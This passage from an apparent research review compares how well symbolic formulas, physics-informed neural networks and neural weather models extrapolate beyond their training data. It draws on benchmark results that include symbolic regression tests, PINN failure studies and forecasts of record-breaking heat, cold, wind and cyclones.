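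They then tested UniSymNet at increasing noise levels on the Feynman set, a standard benchmark of equations from Richard Feynman's physics lectures. They counted a formula as recovered even if it differed from the true one by an added constant or a constant factor.

| Noise level | Formulas recovered | Average share of variance explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 56.9% | 0.979 |
| 0.001 | 50.9% | 0.971 |
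| 0.01 | 44.8% | 0.968 |
| 0.1 | 28.5% | 0.960 |

As noise increased, the share of formulas recovered correctly halved, while the fit hardly changed. At the highest noise level, more than two-thirds of the formulas were wrong. Even without noise, UniSymNet recovered only 41% of the formulas in Livermore, a collection of small problems, although it explained over 99% of the variance every time.

### Why textbook formulas favour the method

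A benchmark made from textbook equations always has a short true formula to find. The data include every variable the formula needs and usually nothing misleading, and the search has the right operators available. None of these conditions is guaranteed with records from a real machine.

Morales and Sheppard removed the Feynman equations that their transformer could not represent and recovered about 61% of the remaining 78. They point out that the variables in most Feynman equations have separable effects, which makes the problems easier for a method that studies one variable at a time.

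Language models have a further advantage because they have probably read the equations. *LLM-SRBench* (Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) found that a language model's error on Feynman problems dropped sharply within the first few attempts, which suggests that the model was recalling the equations more than discovering them. The paper's benchmark of 239 problems is designed to prevent this. In 111 of them, a Feynman equation is rearranged to solve for a different variable. The other 128 combine familiar scientific terms with invented ones, for example in a chemical reaction rate that includes kA²/(1 + βA⁴), where A is a concentration.

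Memory explains only part of the difference in difficulty between the original and rearranged Feynman equations. In *SymbolicLM*, Yao, Hua and colleagues (2026) ran PySR on both sets. The share of formulas whose worst error stayed within a set tolerance fell from 64% on the original equations to 34% on the rearranged ones. PySR isn't trained on text, so it can't have memorized the originals, and the rearranged equations must also be harder in themselves.

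Textbook benchmarks sometimes make a formula too hard to recover. In the benchmark for Newton's law of gravity, each coordinate of the two masses varies by only one unit, so the data barely show how the force depends on distance. According to Morales and Sheppard, only AI Feynman recovered this law, and it used the physical units to do so.

### Language models that propose formulas

A language model can suggest forms that a random search would take a long time to reach. In LLM-SR, one of the methods that Shojaee and colleagues tested, the model writes each candidate as a short Python function with blanks for the constants, which an optimiser fills in. The model then tries to improve the best candidates. LaSR uses a language model to describe in words what successful formulas have in common, and these descriptions guide PySR.

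The best system recovered 31.5% of the rearranged equations with 1,000 calls to a language model per problem. No system recovered more than about 28% of the formulas with invented terms in any of the four sciences covered. Every method was less accurate outside the training range. The methods that recovered more formulas also tended to extrapolate better, which is good evidence that they do so because they find the right form. However, the models tested were small and from 2024 or earlier.

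*Know When the Equation Is Wrong* (Cham, Tama and Wang, 2026) tested extrapolation on 109 of the problems with invented terms. These problems are closer to world models than most symbolic regression tests, because each formula gives the rate at which a system changes. The errors below are squared errors divided by the variance, so always guessing the average would score about 1.

| Method | Median error inside the range | Median error outside |
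|---|---|---|
| LLM-SR | 0.0000042 | 0.0022 |
| Ensemble-SINDy | 0.00000032 | 0.063 |
| Cham and colleagues' search | 0.00000002 | 0.00006 |

Ensemble-SINDy, which fits SINDy many times to resampled data, did better than LLM-SR inside the range and much worse outside. Its fixed list of terms probably lacked some of the invented ones. LLM-SR's error grew about 500-fold outside the range but was still small for the typical problem, equivalent to missing by about 5% of a standard deviation. But a world model would apply such a formula at every step, so small errors could build up.

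More recent language models haven't made numerical search unnecessary. Yao and colleagues found that on a large set of generated formulas, GPT-5.5 alone came within the error tolerance on 34% of problems, while PySR did so on 51%. They also trained a much smaller language model for the task and let it revise its formulas after seeing their errors, and it reached 55%. This test didn't measure extrapolation. *Influence-Guided Symbolic Regression* (2026) reports recovery rates below 10% for every method it compares on LLM-SRBench, with GPT-5 judging whether formulas matched.

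*Language models guide symbolic equation discovery by controlling search* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different division of work, in which a language model chooses the variables, the operators and how deep to search. Symbolic regression then finds and fits the formulas, and fixed numerical measures determine which to keep.

Other tests let the model choose its own experiments. In *DiscoverPhysics* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 worked out the physics of about half of the simulated worlds they explored. Most of GPT-5.5's failures came from never considering the right kind of law, which better fitting can't fix. *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (2026) sets a harder task, in which agents must identify altered physical laws and support their conclusions with evidence from their own exploration. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of cases, while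 ten other models, including Claude Opus 5, never succeeded.

### When nobody can check the formula

Real data rarely come with a true formula for comparison. Ramlan and Kronberger used six data sets, two of them about wine, and judged the formulas only by their predictions. They defined extrapolation more loosely than the studies above, as prediction in regions where training data were sparse. They filled those regions with artificial data by having one model (the teacher) make predictions there, then retrained another (the student) with these predictions added. The models were a neural network, a random forest and PySR formulas chosen by each of the two rules described earlier.

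In the sparse regions, the artificial data helped in 52 of 96 combinations of data set, teacher and student, and 43 of these improvements were statistically significant. Formulas benefited somewhat more often than the other students, in 31 of 48 cases. If the formulas had already captured a reliable law, another model's predictions would be unlikely to improve them this often, so on data like these PySR seems to be producing flexible, readable curves instead.

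Disagreement between formulas can at least give some warning. Cham and colleagues put a margin around each prediction that was meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. Margins based on the errors of LLM-SR's single best formula on held-out data worked inside the training range. Outside that range, the share of true values they contained was within two percentage points of 90% on only 57 of the 109 problems.

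They then kept the 24 best formulas and widened the margin wherever those formulas disagreed, which raised the number to 94. The predictions were no more accurate, and the margins still failed on 15 problems. The margins can fail when all the formulas kept share the same mistake.

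## Does building known physics into a network help it extrapolate?

People who already know the equation that governs a system can build it into a neural network instead of searching for a formula. This helps the network extrapolate if the physics is correct and still constrains predictions outside the data. A penalty for violating the equation often does little beyond the data if it applies only near the data. Incorrect physics makes predictions worse, sometimes with no visible sign during training.

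### Three ways to add physics

The most popular method is the physics-informed neural network, or PINN, which Raissi, Perdikaris and Karniadakis introduced in 2019. Training adds a penalty for breaking the equation:

loss = data error + λ × average of (residual)²

The residual is the amount by which the network's output fails to satisfy the equation, and λ sets how much this counts. For the pendulum, the network would take a time t and output an angle θ(t). The residual would be

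residual = θ″(t) + (g/ℓ) × sin θ(t)

where θ″ is the angular acceleration. The residual is zero whenever the equation of motion holds. Software can calculate θ″ from the network itself, so it can check the residual even at times when nobody measured the angle. In practice it checks a limited set of times, known as collocation points.

Another method guarantees a property through the network's structure. A Hamiltonian neural network, which Greydanus and colleagues proposed in 2019, learns a single quantity H from the position q and momentum p. H plays the role of energy, and the motion follows from Hamilton's equations:

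rate of change of q = ∂H/∂p

rate of change of p = −∂H/∂q

Along any predicted path, H changes at the rate ∂H/∂q × ∂H/∂p − ∂H/∂p × ∂H/∂q, which is zero. The predictions therefore conserve whatever H the network learns, apart from small errors in the simulation.

The last method keeps the known equation and has a network learn what is missing. *Universal Differential Equations for Scientific Machine Learning* (2020) gave this family its name. In a typical case,

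rate of change of the state = known equation + network's correction

Di Natale and colleagues' hybrid model of the bedroom has a similar form.

### Beyond the last collocation point

An ordinary PINN fits one curve to one starting condition instead of computing the next state from the present one, so it isn't really a world model. After the last collocation point, the loss doesn't constrain that curve, and its shape depends on the network's units, as with any other network.

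Fesser, Qiu and D'Amico-Wong (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Extrapolation Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks*, trained these networks on times from 0 to 0.5 and tested them up to time 1. For Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid flow, the relative error was 0.3% inside the training period and 53% after it. The average residual rose from 0.008 to 1.2, so the output no longer obeyed the equation. Adding layers, training longer or using more collocation points in the same period didn't improve extrapolation once a network fitted the training period well.

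The same kind of network extrapolated almost perfectly on two diffusion equations, whose solutions keep their shape as they fade. The solution of Burgers' equation changes shape. To test whether this explains the difference, Fesser and colleagues constructed equations whose solutions contain many wavelengths that all fade at the same rate, and PINNs generally extrapolated those well too. The networks seem to succeed when the solution is easy to continue, so their success doesn't show that they have learned the physical law.

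Some PINNs fail even inside the training period. In *Characterizing possible failure modes in physics-informed neural networks*, Krishnapriyan, Gholami and colleagues (2021) tested PINNs on the equation for a wave that moves at constant speed without changing shape. The error approached 100% when the speed was set above 10. They concluded that the penalty for violating the equation makes training much harder. Starting training with a slow wave and gradually raising the speed to 30 cut the error at that speed from 90% to 2%.

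Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FP64 is All You Need*, found a simpler cause for the failures inside the training period. With standard 32-bit numbers, training stopped too early because the remaining improvements were too small to register. Switching to 64-bit numbers reduced the error from 69% to 0.6% at a speed of 50. This is a good fix for those failures, but it does not constrain the network outside the training period. The PINNs that failed on Burgers' equation after time 0.5 had already fitted the earlier period well.

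In *Improving physics-informed neural network extrapolation via transfer learning and adaptive activation functions*, Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2025) trained a network on times up to 0.5, retrained its last layer to satisfy the equation at 80 collocation points between 0.5 and 0.8, and tested it between 0.8 and 1. Together with adaptive activation functions, the retraining reduced the errors on three equations from 20% to 12%, from 15% to 8% and from 9% to 6%. Some of the gain therefore comes from enforcing the equation closer to the test period.

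Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues computed the correct answers with a standard numerical solver, which steps the same equation forward in time. The solver doesn't need a training period, so time 0.8 is no harder to compute than time 0.5. The explicit model could therefore already extrapolate, but much of that ability was lost when it was built into the PINN.

### The same equation as a penalty and as a model

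Yang, Malpica-Morales and colleagues (2026), in *MPINeuralODE*, compared these two uses of an equation directly. Their networks do work as world models, because they predict how fast two populations change from their present sizes. The true system was the classic predator–prey equation:

rate of change of prey = αx − βxy

rate of change of predators = δxy − γy

Here x is the number of prey, y is the number of predators, and the Greek letters are constants. One network learned only from simulated populations. A second was also penalized when its rates of change differed from the true ones at the states it passed through in training. A third had the same penalty and trained on a wider range of starting populations. The explicit model was the equation with only its four constants to fit. The test covered nearly six population cycles from new starting populations.

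| Model | Squared error, typical starts | Squared error, new starts | Relative drift of a conserved quantity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 1.31 | 20.46 | 1.08 |
| Network with penalty | 2.68 | 16.56 | 0.94 |
| Penalty and wider starts | 3.31 | 15.63 | 0.93 |
| Equation with four fitted constants | 0.00000013 | 0.0000032 | 0.0035 |

The penalty contained the complete true equation, so the penalised network and the explicit model included the same physics. Using the equation as a penalty reduced the error from new starts by 19%, while using it as the form of the model removed nearly all of the error. A squared error of 16 means that predictions typically miss by about 4. The system's balance point is 3 prey and 1.5 predators, so none of the networks was much use.

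Yang and colleagues give the same explanation as for PINNs, that the penalty shapes the network only where training runs go, and the network can drift elsewhere. They treat the explicit model as an upper limit because ecologists don't know the exact equation in practice. The penalty made little difference even though the shift in this test was mild, with new starting points from the same general region as the training data.

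### Conserving energy by design

A Hamiltonian network's guarantee applies everywhere, including where there are no data. *A matched-integrator evaluation of Hamiltonian neural networks on pendulum and Kepler dynamics* (Kemunto, Gaba and Tewe, 2026) compared one with a plain network of almost the same size. Both learned from the same pendulum simulations, each lasting 10 time units. The researchers then ran both networks for 100 units, or about 16 swings.

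The plain network's energy error kept growing and reached 0.009. The Hamiltonian network's energy error levelled off at about 0.0002 within the first swing and was 42 times smaller by the end. The Hamiltonian network's squared error in the pendulum's path was 15.8 times smaller.

The levelling off follows from the guarantee that the learned energy stays constant. This means the true energy can drift by at most twice the largest gap between the two. Kemunto and colleagues measured a largest gap of 0.0002 over the main training region, so the true energy can drift by at most about 0.0004 there, however long the simulation runs.

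But this limit holds only where the learned energy is accurate. The experiment tested longer times but not wider swings. If the pendulum were released from 170 degrees, the network would still conserve its learned energy, but nothing would ensure that energy was correct so far from the data.

The Hamiltonian network's advantage also depended on having enough data. With only 8 training swings, the plain network predicted the rates of change about twice as accurately, but the Hamiltonian network did better with 16 or more. On simulated planetary orbits, the plain network's squared error was 5.5 times the Hamiltonian network's after about 1.6 orbits. But by then even the Hamiltonian network's typical error was roughly as large as the orbit's radius.

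Noise can remove the benefit of built-in structure. *Prediction Is Not Physics* (2026) compared networks that learn a conserved quantity from data. A structured network did best on clean data, but with 1% noise a black-box network beat it on two of the three systems.

Energy conservation may not be the main reason Hamiltonian networks work. *Deconstructing the Inductive Biases of Hamiltonian Neural Networks* (2022) separated their built-in assumptions and found that a weaker one, that the system is second-order, could improve ordinary networks by itself. In a second-order system, forces determine accelerations, and positions follow from those. This assumption also holds for systems with friction, where energy is not conserved.

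Engineers can build in other exact laws more simply. In a climate model, for instance, a network can predict all but a few of the energy and water flows, and a fixed final layer can calculate the rest so that the totals balance. *Enforcing Analytic Constraints in Neural-Networks Emulating Physical Systems* (Beucler, Pritchard and colleagues, 2019) found that such layers conserved these totals almost exactly without making the network less accurate. However, a conservation law rules out only some errors, since a forecast whose totals balance can still put the rain in the wrong place.

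### Known equations with learned corrections

NeuralGCM, an atmospheric model developed at Google Research, is probably the best-known hybrid of this kind. According to *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI emulator, ACE2* (2025), a conventional solver simulates large-scale air movements, and a neural network adds the effects of processes too small for the model's grid, such as individual clouds. The network learned these effects from weather records for 1979–2017, using forecasts of up to five days.

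Kochkov and colleagues, who introduced NeuralGCM in 2024, tested it on a warmer world by raising the sea surface temperature everywhere. According to *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* (2026), NeuralGCM reproduced several expected changes at 1 °C and 2 °C of warming but departed from physics-based expectations at 4 °C. Nobody has observed such a world, so these expectations also come from models and theory.

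The learned part more likely caused the failure, because the equations for moving air still hold in a warmer climate, while the network was trained only on clouds in the present climate. This is an inference, since researchers have barely studied why the model succeeds or fails under lasting warming. If it is right, a hybrid can extrapolate only as far as its learned correction does, unless that correction is too small to matter.

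### When the physics is wrong

Suppose a real pendulum loses 1% of its energy on each swing. After 100 swings it has 37% left, but a standard Hamiltonian network has to predict that it has lost none. No amount of data can correct this, because the network's structure rules out the right answer. If training only penalized violations of energy conservation, enough data could outweigh the penalty. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) makes the general point that a wrong built-in law biases a model in ways a penalty would not.

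Penalties have a different problem, which is that the training loss may not reveal a mistake in the equations. *Silent Failures in Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (2026) changed the constants in three equations before training PINNs on them. The training loss was as low as with the correct constants, or lower, but the solutions were off by up to 71%.

The loss of a physics-informed neural network (PINN) measures how well its output satisfies the equation supplied, whether or not that equation describes the real system. *Parameter misspecification in physics-informed neural networks* (2026) describes a way to find out which equation a PINN has learned. Its test case is fluid in a box with a moving lid, where the key constant is the Reynolds number, which compares the fluid's momentum with its viscosity. The researchers froze each trained network and calculated its residual, the amount by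 which its output fails to satisfy the equation, for many Reynolds numbers. The residual was lowest at 99 to 103 for networks trained with the correct value of 100, and at 149 to 152 for those trained with a wrong value of 150.

The constant can be recovered from the network with some work, while in an explicit model anyone could read it directly. Either way, someone has to know that the real fluid's value is 100.

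Wrong constants are a fairly mild error compared with wrong equations. *Multi-resolution partial differential equations preserved learning framework for spatiotemporal dynamics* (2022) reports an extreme case, in which the equation terms built into a network came from an entirely different physical process, and the network's accuracy in new settings suffered. Outside physics, people may have no true law to build in. *SciML in the Wild* (2026) applied a penalty based on a rule of thumb to data from 23 countries, and removing it often improved the predictions. One reason given is that crises and policy shocks break the penalty's assumption of smooth change.

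People can partly repair a wrong equation by learning a correction to it. *Physics-guided correction for operator learning under model misspecification* (2026) did this with a second network on four problems, including fluid flow and the stretching of rubber-like materials, and substantially reduced the errors. But the second network needs data that show where the equation fails, and it has the usual difficulty extrapolating beyond those data.

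### Weak baselines

If a numerical solver with the right equation extrapolates better than a network, the main remaining reason to use the network is speed. *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) reviewed the evidence for that speed advantage on fluid equations. Of the 76 papers it found reporting that a learned solver beat a standard numerical one, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline.

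McGreivy and Hakim argue that a fair comparison has to follow two rules. It must compare the two methods at equal accuracy or equal running time, because any numerical solver can be made many times faster by using a coarser grid. It must also use a numerical method that is efficient for the problem. When they repeated ten of the comparisons with stronger baselines, the numerical method won seven. They left PINNs out of the review because standard methods were already known to beat them at solving a given equation.

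Several later studies adopted the equal-accuracy rule. *Generalized Neural Operator for Parametric and Boundary-Value Problems* (2026) coarsened the numerical solver's grid until its accuracy matched the network's. The network was still faster than the solver, but the paper notes that many existing networks would be slower under this test. *Breakeven complexity* (2026) compares each learned solver with the cheapest numerical solver that is at least as accurate.

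In all three benchmarks of *Cost-Accuracy Trade-offs* (2026), learned solvers were much faster than good numerical solvers when low or moderate accuracy was enough, but they couldn't compete at high accuracy. These figures leave out the computation used for training. *Classical, Machine Learning, and Hybrid Solvers for Partial Differential Equations* (2026) reproduced one learned solver whose training took as much computation as 5.7 million runs of the numerical solver, and in the cases tested it never saved enough computation to make up for that.

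These studies mostly measure speed, so they are only indirect evidence about extrapolation. But the last one also graded the evidence for different kinds of claims in three case studies. Claims of accuracy on familiar data had reasonable support in at least some cases, while claims about speed, efficiency, physical structure and generalization got the lowest grades.

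## Do physics-based models beat neural ones on record-breaking weather?

Weather forecasting is probably the largest real-world test of explicit models against neural ones, because both kinds forecast the same atmosphere every day. These models work like world models, except that they leave out actions, since forecasters can't affect the weather.

Whether physics-based models do better on record-breaking weather depends on which neural models they are compared with. ECMWF's physics-based model beat an earlier generation of neural models, each of which gave a single forecast close to the average of the possible outcomes. Newer neural models forecast a range of outcomes, and they have beaten ECMWF's physics-based forecasts on record heat and mostly on record cold, with mixed results on wind. ECMWF's model is a huge simulator, so these results aren't evidence about short formulas.

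### Stepping the atmosphere forward

A numerical weather model divides the atmosphere into cells and stores the temperature, pressure, wind and humidity in each one. Physical laws give the rate at which each quantity is changing. The computer multiplies these rates by a short time step, updates every cell and starts again. One term in the temperature equation, for example, describes the wind bringing in warmer or cooler air:

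rate of change of temperature = −(wind speed) × (change in temperature per metre downwind)

If a wind of 10 metres per second blows from a direction in which the air gets 1 °C warmer every 100 km, the cell warms by 0.06 °C in ten minutes. This holds whether the cell is at 20 °C or hotter than ever before. Clouds and other processes smaller than a cell need approximations, which may be less reliable in new conditions.

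A neural model replaces the equations with a network that takes in the state of the whole atmosphere and outputs its state a few hours later, typically six. It then uses its own output as the next input. Most neural models learn from ERA5, ECMWF's reconstruction of past weather, usually starting in 1979. ERA5 combines observations with a physics-based model. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) points out that neural models therefore depend on physics-based ones for their training data as well as their starting conditions.

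### A win for physics

Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, counted a record whenever the temperature or wind at a place went beyond its 1979–2017 extreme for that calendar month. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. Each record is one grid cell at one time, so one heatwave can contribute many.

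The explicit model was HRES, a single high-resolution run of ECMWF's system. The main neural models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Fuxi. Over all of 2020, the neural models mostly had smaller errors than HRES, although Pangu-Weather did worse on temperature. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time (how far ahead the forecast is). The gap was widest in forecasts a few days ahead or less. The pattern was the same in 2018.

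The neural models forecast too few records. They also tended to predict temperatures too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the record was broken. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the neural models' predictions have a soft cap near the most extreme value in the training data, while physical laws have no such cap.

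They also tested a version of GraphCast that its developers had trained further on ECMWF data from 2016–2021, which includes the test year, 2020. HRES still beat this version on records, which counts against this as the full explanation, since the model had already trained on the weather it was forecasting.

### Forecasting the average

Wessel and colleagues object that these neural models were trained to forecast an average. If Y is the uncertain outcome and x is the forecast, then

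expected squared error = (x − average of Y)² + variance of Y

Only the first term depends on the forecast x, and it is zero when x is the average. Suppose a city's record is 41 °C and tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38, 40 or 42 °C. The forecast with the lowest expected squared error is 40 °C. A model trained to minimize squared error therefore won't forecast a record, although there is a one-in-three chance of one. If the record is broken, the forecast will be 2 °C too low.

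Selecting only the biggest records makes such forecasts look even worse. In *Beyond the record*, Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues (2026) show that this selection alone can produce errors that grow with the margin of the record, even if every forecast is a perfect average. The growing errors are therefore weak evidence of a cap.

*Weather Emulators at the Frontier of Heat Extremes Predictability* (2026) tested six neural models on forecasts 10 to 15 days ahead. The neural models did better than physics-based models on several standard measures but generally correctly predicted fewer heat extremes than ECMWF's model, largely because their forecasts were too smooth.

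HRES simulates one possible future, so it can forecast records about as often as they occur. But in the example above, even a perfect single run would be 2 °C too low on average on days that reach 42 °C, because the run is equally likely to give 38, 40 or 42 °C. So averaging explains why the neural models forecast too few records, but it explains less fully why HRES has smaller errors on those records.

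HRES also benefited from being scored only on days with records, because such a score ignores false alarms. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, counted both misses and false alarms in forecasts for 2022. The neural models were GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and the newer Aurora. Zhongwei Zhang, the lead author of the study that favoured HRES, is a co-author.

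| Type of record | Records HRES missed | Records the neural models missed | HRES record forecasts that were false alarms | Neural record forecasts that were false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47% | 70–82% | 65% | 29–50% |
| Cold | 49% | 65–94% | 46% | 22–43% |
| Wind | 62% | 90–96% | 62% | 36–76% |

HRES forecast 52% more heat records than occurred, though its totals for cold and wind records were about right. On a score that includes false alarms, all three neural models beat HRES at longer lead times. But that score can penalise a false alarm three times as heavily as a comparable miss, which is probably the wrong balance for someone issuing heat warnings. Biegert and colleagues found that the four models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about records. The models differed mainly in how readily they forecast one.

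The result for heat and cold records also depends on which estimate of the weather the forecasts are scored against. Nobody has measured the temperature in every grid cell, so researchers use either ERA5 or ECMWF's operational analysis, the estimate of current weather from which its forecasts start. In their main test, Zhang and colleagues scored the neural models against ERA5 and HRES against the analysis. Van Velthoven and colleagues repeated the 2020 comparison using the same reference for every model. On the heat and cold records found in ERA5, all three neural models had smaller errors than HRES when scored against ERA5, but HRES had the smallest errors when all the models were scored against the analysis. For wind records, HRES had smaller errors with either reference.

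### Forecasting a range

Weather centres handle uncertainty by running an ensemble, a set of forecasts that differ slightly in their starting conditions or in the model. ECMWF's ensemble has 50 members. Newer neural models, such as GenCast and WeatherNext 2, also produce ensembles and are trained to predict the whole range of outcomes. Comparing their ensembles with physics-based ones avoids the problem of comparing an average with a single run.

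Wessel and colleagues compared these ensembles on heat in 2022, at lead times of up to five days. An ensemble gives no warning of a record that is hotter than all of its members predicted.

| Ensemble | Heat records above every member |
|---|---|
| ECMWF physics-based | 39–45% |
| WeatherNext 2 | 9–17% |
| GenCast | 11–21% |
| ECMWF physics-based, after statistical correction | 9–16% |

The members of the physics-based ensemble were too similar to one another, and the actual temperature was above their range far more often than below it. When London broke its July temperature record on 19 July 2022, the temperature was higher than every member of the physics-based ensemble had predicted, both 36 and 12 hours earlier. The neural ensembles, especially GenCast, assigned substantial probability to temperatures near the actual one.

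The last row of the table shows the effect of post-processing, a routine correction at many weather centres. For each place and lead time, it replaces the ensemble with a bell curve:

centre = a + b × (ensemble average) + seasonal adjustment

variance = γ + δ × (ensemble variance)

The researchers fitted the short formula's constants to forecasts from 2018 and 2019. The formula removed the gap in missed records, so much of the physics-based ensemble's deficit came from errors in its average and spread that are detectable in past forecasts. The deficit isn't evidence that the physical laws fail in record heat.

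However, the correction didn't remove the whole deficit. Only about 72% as many records occurred as the corrected ensemble forecast. The Brier score accounts for this overforecasting by averaging the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 for a record, 0 otherwise). Compared with the uncorrected physics-based ensemble, Brier scores for heat records three days ahead were 14% better for the corrected ensemble, 21% better for GenCast and 24% better for WeatherNext 2.

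These results come from scoring the forecasts against ECMWF's analysis. Scoring them against ERA5 gave mixed results, and the physics-based ensemble had better Brier scores than both neural ensembles at some lead times. The two datasets often differ on whether a record occurred, and only about half of the 2022 heat records in ERA5 were also records in the analysis.

Measurements from 5,778 weather stations are a more independent check. At these stations, 62–63% of heat records were hotter than any member of the physics-based ensemble predicted, compared with 50–52% for the neural ensembles. The neural models still did better, but every ensemble missed at least half of the heat records.

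### Were the records new to the neural models?

A temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum may not be new to a model that trained on later years. According to Van Velthoven and colleagues, WeatherNext 2 trained on data through 2021 for its 2022 forecasts. Some of the heat records that Wessel and colleagues counted may therefore be within the range of its training data for those places. The same is true of some models that Biegert and colleagues tested. Aurora's training data, for example, included 2018 to 2020.

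Van Velthoven and colleagues avoided this problem by counting 2022 records relative to 1979–2021. They tested WeatherNext 2 and three other neural ensembles whose training data ended in 2018 or 2019: ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and GenCast-mini, a small version of GenCast. Measured against ERA5, all four beat the physics-based ensemble on heat and cold records at every lead time tested, from two to ten days. Training on recent years can't explain this result for the three models with earlier training cutoffs.

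But these networks train on weather from the whole globe, and a local record may be ordinary somewhere else. For example, a temperature that London has never reached is common in Baghdad. GraphCast forecast Dubai's unprecedented rainfall of 2024 well, perhaps because similar extremes had happened in other regions, an effect that *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* calls translocation. The results on local records are therefore good evidence that neural models can generalize from one place to another, but weaker evidence that they can extrapolate beyond everything in the training data.

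### Heat, cold and wind

The table compares the four neural ensembles with the physics-based one on two-day forecasts for 2022, measured against ERA5. The score measures errors in the probabilities given to values beyond a threshold, and it includes days without records. The two thresholds are the old record and a value two standard deviations beyond it, where the standard deviation measures how much that month's extreme varies from year to year.

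| Type of record | Neural score at the old record | Neural score two standard deviations beyond | Cases beyond the further threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 18–34% better | 55–62% better | 28 |
| Cold | 34–41% better | 20–42% better | 203 |
| Wind | Three models 16–19% better, one 29% worse | Three models better, one 36% worse | 200 |

It is fairly well settled that neural ensembles can forecast local heat records at least as well as the physics-based ensemble of 2022. At the further threshold, WeatherNext 2 improved on the physics-based ensemble, which forecast such extreme heat about eight times too often, mainly by avoiding these false alarms. But in the 28 cases where the extreme heat did occur, WeatherNext 2's forecasts were about 18% worse than the physics-based ones.

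Van Velthoven and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of reference data may partly explain these false alarms, because the records come from ERA5 and the physics-based model's climate differs slightly from ERA5's. Measured against the analysis instead, the three models that started from ERA5 generally did worse than the physics-based ensemble at the old record, but mostly better far beyond it.

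Fewer studies have tested neural ensembles on cold, but the evidence from record-breaking cases is stronger. In the 203 most extreme cases, WeatherNext 2's average error on this score was 0.38 °C, about half of the physics-based ensemble's 0.74 °C. When the forecasts were scored against the analysis, WeatherNext 2 and ArchesWeatherGen still beat the physics-based ensemble throughout, while the other two sometimes only matched it or did worse. The neural models are probably better at forecasting record cold, but the evidence comes from a single year.

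The question remains open for wind. HRES had smaller errors on wind records than the older neural models, whichever measure was used. Among the newer neural models, only ArchesWeatherGen beat the physics-based ensemble at every lead time and threshold, and GenCast-mini always did worse than the ensemble. The grid cells in this test were about 170 km wide at the equator, too coarse to show local gusts.

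Tropical cyclones show a similar split between location and wind strength. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) found that FGN, the neural model behind WeatherNext 2, forecast the location of about 90% of 41 storms in 2025 better than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did. But FGN's peak winds were usually too weak, and the ensemble's were closer to the analysis.

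Better training data can fix much of this weakness. In *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* (2026), Alet, Andersson and colleagues trained a neural model on weather data and records of nearly 5,000 cyclones. Its three-day wind speed forecasts had an average error 3.75 knots smaller than those of HAFS, a specialised physics-based hurricane model. However, an average of conventional models still predicted wind speed more accurately at long lead times.

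### Storms stronger than any in the training data

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested extrapolation more directly. They removed from the training data every moment when air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Stronger storms have lower pressure at their centre, so this roughly meant removing every tropical cyclone of Category 3 or above. They then trained the neural model FourCastNet from scratch and tested it on 20 Category 5 storms, whose pressure in ERA5 falls below 970 hectopascals.

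The retrained model's forecasts barely went below 980. If a storm was already stronger than any in the training data when the forecast began, the model wrongly predicted that it would weaken. Another version, which kept the strong storms but had the same amount of data removed at random, forecast Category 5 storms about as well as the version trained on everything. All versions used the same network and training procedure, so the objection about averages can't explain the difference between them. This comparison is the best evidence that a neural weather model can fail to extrapolate.

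The retrained model performed as well as the others on ordinary weather and weaker cyclones, so a standard evaluation would not have revealed the failure.

When the researchers removed strong cyclones from only one ocean basin, such as the western Pacific, the model could still forecast many intense storms there, though less well than with the full data. It had apparently learned from strong cyclones in other oceans. Strong mid-latitude storms didn't help, even though some have equally low pressure, because a different physical process drives them. The training data seem to need examples of storms driven by the same process.

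Adding a physical constraint might not have helped. In real cyclones, the pressure force pushing air inward nearly balances the outward forces from the air's rotation and the Earth's. Neither version of FourCastNet reproduced this balance near the storm's centre, even though one of them forecast Category 5 storms fairly well.

FourCastNet is an older model that gives single forecasts, and the experiment didn't compare it with a physics-based model. In October 2026, *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* still called it an open question whether neural models can produce events more extreme than any they trained on. In *Surface temperature extremes produced by huge machine learning hindcasts of summer 2023*, Risser (2026) reports a neural ensemble that produced hotter heatwaves than those observed. Over nearly a third of the world's land, these heatwaves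 were also well outside the range of traditional forecasts. This is evidence against a hard cap on neural forecasts at observed temperatures, but nobody can check whether heatwaves that never happened were realistic.

### A warmer climate

Climate change shifts the whole distribution of weather, which is a larger departure from the training data than a local record. *Forecasting the Future with Yesterday's Climate* (2025) tests three neural forecasting models on the climates of 1955, 2023 and a simulated 2049. Their forecasts were generally too warm for 1955, slightly too cold for 2023 and clearly too cold for 2049. We would expect these errors if the models bias their forecasts towards the climate they trained on.

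Neural models drift further towards their training climate the longer they run. *WIND* (2026) reports that models started from a warmer atmosphere drift back in this way unless something prevents it. In one-day forecasts, the paper's own model stayed warm when the researchers fixed the global average at each step and let the network predict the local weather. This method requires people to supply the amount of global warming, so the network doesn't have to predict it.

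Neural climate models avoid some of this drift by taking sea surface temperatures as an input. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) gave several of these models the temperatures for 1979–2024. The models reproduced that period's climate about as well as a conventional physics-based model, but some underestimated the warming trend. Their predictions diverged from one another in tests outside the training conditions, so at least some must have been wrong.

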